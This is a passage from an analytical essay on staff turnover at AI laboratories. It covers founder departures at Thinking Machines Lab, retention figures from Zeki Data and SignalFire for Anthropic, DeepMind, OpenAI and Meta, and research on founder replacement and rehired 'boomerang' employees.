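In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), Ewens and Marx studied a different kind of loss, the replacement of founders at start-ups backed by venture capital. They found that replacing a founder appeared to improve a company's performance. Companies that replaced a founder did worse in a simple comparison, but investors are more likely to replace the founders of companies that are already struggling. To allow for this, Ewens and Marx used changes to non-compete laws in 14 American states, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unconnected with any one start-up.

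These results are compatible, because losing a good founder by accident does damage, while removing one who is no longer right for the job can help. Which of these Zoph's departure resembles depends on which account of the dispute is right. If he had been doing his job badly for months, as people on the company's side told reporters, replacing him with Chintala could have been an improvement. If he was working well and Murati fired him because he might leave, the company lost someone useful, although it may have been about to lose him anyway.

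Murati didn't choose to lose Tulloch, Metz or Weng, so their departures look more like the harmful kind. Still, most companies in both studies were very different from a neolab, and a billionaire-backed laboratory can replace people in ways that a new restaurant or a small software firm can't.

### What the staffing data show

The most recent data on movement between laboratories come from Zeki Data, a British company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in August 2026 Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, engineers and similar technical staff but left out managers and executives, so a chief technology officer such as Zoph would not appear in the data.

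Zeki's main measure is the number of people who join a company for each one who leaves. At Google DeepMind this number fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who had left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

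Earlier figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million careers, cover how many of the people each company hired in the previous two years had stayed. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires from that period.

| Company | Recent hires still there, 2025 (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
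|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

Zeki's ratio depends on hiring as much as on departures, which makes it easy to misread. If two laboratories each have 1,000 staff and lose 100 in a year, their staff are equally likely to leave. But if one hires 200 people and the other hires 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10.

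The growth figures help to separate the two. For each person who left OpenAI in 2025, 5.7 joined, a net gain of 4.7. At a growth rate of 97%, that means about 21 departures a year for every 100 people on staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about seven for Anthropic. These are rough estimates, because the growth rates appear to be averages over several years. The method doesn't work for DeepMind, because the result ranges from two to 27 depending on whether one uses its ratio from 2023 or 2026.

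Even so, Anthropic seems to keep its staff much better than OpenAI does, which agrees with SignalFire's figures. The decline in DeepMind's ratio is also probably real, since it is so large, but a ratio of two still means DeepMind is growing.

### Whether small companies lose people faster

Neither set of published figures includes Thinking Machines Lab, but a rough comparison is possible. By mid-May 2026 the company had lost 13 of its 42 founding team members, so it had kept 69% of them after about 15 months. This is close to the 67% that SignalFire found at OpenAI and better than Meta's 64%, though clearly worse than Anthropic or DeepMind. The employees in SignalFire's data had joined at various times over two years, so on average they had probably also been in their jobs for about 15 months.

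The company also did well by Zeki's measure. Its staff grew from about 30 at launch to around 140 in April 2026. If 25 people had left by then (an assumed but fairly high number), it would have hired 135, or more than five for each departure. That ratio is about the same as OpenAI's in 2025 and far above DeepMind's recent one.

The company's ordinary turnover was unremarkable, but its loss of founders was much more unusual. Still, it is not surprising for a start-up to lose one founder. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, have since left DeepMind, or about 11% a year. If each of six founders has an 11% chance of leaving in any year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is about even.

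On the same assumptions, though, the chance that four of six founders would leave within 17 months, as happened at Thinking Machines Lab, is about one in 150. Anthropic is just as unusual in the other direction, since the chance that all seven of its founders would stay from January 2021 until October 2026 is less than one in 100.

Founders don't decide independently, which is probably the main reason these results look so unlikely. Metz resigned in the middle of a meeting about Zoph's firing, and Wu and Ba left xAI within a day of each other. Founders all have reasons to stay while they get on and the company prospers, but several may leave at once if they fall out. Knowing that former laboratory staff founded a company does little to help an investor predict which will happen, because this is equally true of Anthropic, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

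Each departure hurts a small company more, even when it loses people no faster than a large one. Thinking Machines Lab lost perhaps a twentieth of its staff when five people left in a week. DeepMind would have to lose hundreds of people to lose the same share. Its losses still worried investors, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026), which attributed a fall of more than 5% in Google's share price to the news about Shazeer and Jumper. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since shares were falling around the world at about the same time.

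### Whether boomerang hires are different

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz became boomerang hires, the usual term for employees who return to a company they left, when OpenAI rehired them. Shazeer also became one when he returned to Google in 2024. An employer might expect such people to be a safe choice because it knows their work and they know what working there is like.

Research partly supports this. *In with the Old?* (2021), by Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, compared about 2,000 rehired employees with nearly 11,000 new ones at a large healthcare organisation. The rehired employees, who already knew whom to ask and how things worked, did better, especially in their first months and in jobs that required a lot of coordination with colleagues.

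Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found less encouraging results in *Welcome Back?* (2021), a study of managers at a large retailer. Managers who came back performed about as well as they had before they left, while those promoted from within or hired from outside improved more over time. Returning managers were also more likely to leave again, often for reasons similar to the first time.

Both studies are large and reasonably careful, but neither covers people like Zoph, whom companies such as Meta and Google compete to hire. Each study also covered only one employer, and the two looked at different jobs, which may be why one's findings are so much more favourable than the other's.

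The finding about repeated reasons fits Shazeer fairly well. He first left Google because he found it slow and unwilling to take risks, and Kahn writes that current and former staff still describe it that way. But Shazeer hasn't said why he left the second time. Kahn doubts that money was the main reason, since Shazeer was already extremely rich, and assumes that any obligation to stay at Google under the 2024 deal had ended.

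Zoph's return was different because OpenAI gave him a different job. Knowing how to get things done in OpenAI's research department would have helped him less in running its business products, and much of the company had changed in the sixteen months he was away. If the healthcare study's findings apply to his case, OpenAI would have got more out of him by giving him his old work back, which is roughly what Google then did.

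Three of these four people left again within two years. But they are a small and famous group, so the same warning applies to them as to the start-ups. OpenAI and Google have probably rehired many researchers who then stayed, and Schoenholz may be one of them.
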